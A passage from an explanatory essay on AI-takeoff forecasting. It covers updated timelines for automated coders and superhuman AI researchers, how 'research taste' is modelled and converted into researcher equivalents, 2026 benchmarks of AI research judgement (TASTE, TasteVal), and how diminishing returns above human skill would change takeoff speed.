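Fairly small disagreements about people and machines can therefore change whether a forecast shows research driven by taste alone slowing down or speeding up. The same update made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower by including the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better software.

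### A forecast that moved quickly

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

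All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. When they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

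Lifland and colleagues say that the model was wrong and that they don't yet know why. That is a reason to distrust its takeoff forecasts too, which could be either too fast or too slow. The new dates also depend heavily on METR's estimate, which has a wide range.

A small pilot experiment offers more direct evidence that newer AI speeds up AI research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making a model-training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But this was one task with an easily measured result, and researchers who work faster may still have to wait for chips.

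### Is the best researcher 3.7 times as good?

The December model sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and puts a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs higher, at 3.7. It assumes that every SD multiplies taste by the same factor, about 1.5:

taste = 3.7^(SDs above the median / 3.1)

The formula is plausible within the human range. It puts a researcher at the 99th percentile at 2.7 times the median, close to the factor of 2.9 for physicists' citations after removing luck. But citations don't measure taste, and the AI companies' researchers are already a highly selected group.

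The modellers also used a survey of 12 people to compare the rise in taste per SD from the 90th percentile to the top with the rise per SD from the median to the top. If every SD multiplies taste by the same factor, the ratio of the first to the second should be 1. The median answer was 1.01 if the researchers belong to a population of 1,000, and 0.95 if the population is 100. One of the modellers advised taking these results "with a huge grain of salt".

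The survey has no data on skill above that of the best human. A researcher whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median would be 9.3 SDs above the median. The formula puts that researcher's taste at 3.7³ (about 50) times the median. No one has ever observed a researcher at that level, and an outside researcher who went through the model with its developers had no idea whether 50 was right.

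The modellers accept that the growth can't continue forever, and include a ceiling that slows it only far above the human range. Their model averages taste across a company, but a few of its best people may choose the direction for everyone else. If so, the average understates those people's contribution. The model also doesn't account for people and AI having different strengths in choosing research, which could make a mixed team better than either alone.

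### Turning skill into extra researchers

Tom Davidson, who also models AI takeoff, converts skill into an equivalent number of researchers. In one of his examples, making every researcher one standard deviation (SD) more skilled helps as much as having three times as many researchers, and either change makes progress 1.5 times as fast. He assumes that each further SD has the same effect. A genius who makes progress ten times as fast is then 5.7 SDs better, which is equivalent to having about 500 times as many researchers.

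Davidson knows that no crowd of average researchers could replace such a genius. He also knows that hiring more people eventually stops helping, whereas in his model it helps without limit. He hopes these errors roughly cancel, because most of the "extra researchers" in the model represent greater skill. The AI Futures Project considers research taste a much more natural unit than numbers of workers.

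The size of the effect is uncertain even if the conversion is sound. Davidson's median assumptions implied that one order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute makes research four times as fast. He got 2.2 times when he recalculated the figure from a survey of researchers at AI companies and Greenblatt's estimate of the OOMs between a worse and a better expert. Over six OOMs, the first figure multiplies the pace of research by about 4,100 and the second by about 110. Part of the difference arises because, in Greenblatt's estimate, some of each OOM goes to speed and extra copies.

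Another argument is that extra skill is more useful above the human range than within it. The tenth-best researcher works on problems that nine better people have already had a chance to solve, but an AI system better than everyone can find ideas that none of them could. Davidson guesses that replacing the tenth-best researcher with the best might speed up progress about as much as replacing the median researcher with a top one, though nobody has measured this.

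### How good is AI's research judgement now?

Two tests from 2026 suggest very different answers. In *TASTE*, published in August, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to predict which of two AI safety research proposals would be preferred by experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, based on questions drawn from real proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

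The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, chosen because a researcher confidently scored one at least two points higher out of five. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none was clearly better than chance (50%). Random guessing would score at least 60% on 92 pairs about one time in 25, and Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, so even the best score could be luck. But Fable 5 scored only 48% when it reasoned less, which suggests that some of its lead is real.

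Changing the order of the two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a question.

However, human judgement is an unreliable standard. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed only 53% of the time when they compared answers to the same question. The 77% comes from pairs selected partly because someone found the choice clear. The test also measures agreement with people, so a model would lose marks for correctly rating an idea higher than the researchers did.

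*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured taste by results. Models designed a series of experiments for eight AI research problems, while a separate AI system wrote all the code. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computation for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

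If those experts were typical researchers at an AI company, a factor of 2.3 would put Opus 5.5 two standard deviations above the median on the AI Futures Model's scale. The factor for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, leading models would reach 3.7, the AI Futures Model's figure for a top researcher, about two months after Opus 5.5, compared with almost ten months at the earlier pace of a doubling every 14 months. However, the final scores show no acceleration, so the faster trend may not last.

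The two results are compatible because the tests measure different parts of research. In *TasteVal*, the problem is fixed and an experiment shows whether an idea worked. In *TASTE*, the model must judge which problem is worth pursuing before anyone has tried it. One *TASTE* researcher expects models' taste to improve much more in research that is easy to check.

To automate its research fully, a company needs AI that has experimental taste and can also choose which problems to work on. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports early evidence from Epoch AI's InnovationEval that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D. A model with excellent experimental taste could still speed up a company's work a great deal if people kept choosing the problems.

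### If extra skill stops paying off

Greenblatt thinks returns could fall sharply just above the human range even if they show no sign of falling within it. Suppose the best researcher really is 3.7 times as good as the median. The value of a system 9.3 SDs above the median then depends on what happens beyond the best human:

| Effect of each further SD | Taste at 9.3 SDs (median researcher = 1) |
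|---|---|
| Multiplies taste by the same factor as before | 51 |
| Has half the effect on a logarithmic scale | 14 |
| Adds the same fixed amount as before | 9 |
| Adds nothing | 3.7 |

All four rows fit the same evidence about people, and the 12-person survey can't tell us which is right.

The choice also affects how long a takeoff lasts. The following estimates use Kokotajlo's August figures, with β at its December value and no growth in chips. If returns continue as before and the first doubling of research speed above the human level takes one year, three doublings take about 2.7 years, because each is shorter than the last. If each SD instead has only half its former effect, that first doubling takes 2.7 years, each later one takes 1.6 times as long as the one before, and all three take about 14 years.

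More chips would shorten the 14 years, and faster or more numerous copies might make up for some of the missing skill. AI in such a world could still reach 15 SDs above the median, far outside the human range, and meet the definition of superintelligence. But it might do research only a few times better than the best human.
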